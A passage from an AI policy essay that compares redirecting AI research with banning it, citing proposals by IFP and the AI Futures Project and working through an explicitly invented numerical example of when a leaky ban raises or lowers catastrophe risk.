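IFP proposes an alternative to a general halt. Officials would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as making existing AI more widely available, developing new applications, improving safety, or strengthening defences against cyberattacks and disease.

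IFP fears that without such preparation, a frightened public would demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres. Its policies should therefore target only serious and irreversible harms and avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out measures they consider useful even if the danger proves small, including research on verification and a data centre that outsiders could fully check. They are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm.

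The AI Futures Project has proposed a similar policy, under which companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. The third row of Gan's table uses these shares, and the risk there falls from 80 to 41 percent even though the rival keeps racing. Customers would lose less than under a ban, and companies would keep most of their income.

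Redirecting research is easier to accept than a ban and easier to reverse. The ease of reversal is also a weakness, because a company could switch the same chips back to training within days. IFP says that AI might still improve much faster under its proposal than it does today. That may be acceptable if society can adapt to each new system, but not if any superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal. Someone who expects it to be fatal would see redirection as preparation for a ban, not as a substitute for one.

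### When a leaky ban does more harm than good

A ban with gaps can make the outcome worse if it stops careful developers and leaves careless ones free. Suppose that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if a careful developer builds it first, and an 80 percent chance if a careless one does. Without a ban, the careless developer has a 10 percent chance of being first, so the overall risk is 53 percent. Now suppose a one-year ban allows careful developers to reduce their risk to 40 percent. The ban lowers the overall risk as long as the careless developer's chance of being first stays below about 33 percent. If careful developers reduce their risk only to 48 percent during the year, the limit is about 16 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a ban can reduce risk despite more evasion when careful developers use the time to make their systems safer.

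A ban is most likely to backfire when it covers only one country, a less careful rival is close behind, and the pause lasts longer than that country's lead. A ban covering many countries can also backfire if it blocks useful safety research while other dangers grow, or if chips and methods accumulate during the pause and governments can't control how development restarts. Enforcing a ban could do more damage than the development that evades it if enforcement led to war between nuclear powers or gave one government unchecked control over AI.

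A ban imposed long before AI became dangerous might reduce the risk very little and still use up the public's patience. If it then collapsed, governments might be unwilling to try again later, when a delay would help far more.
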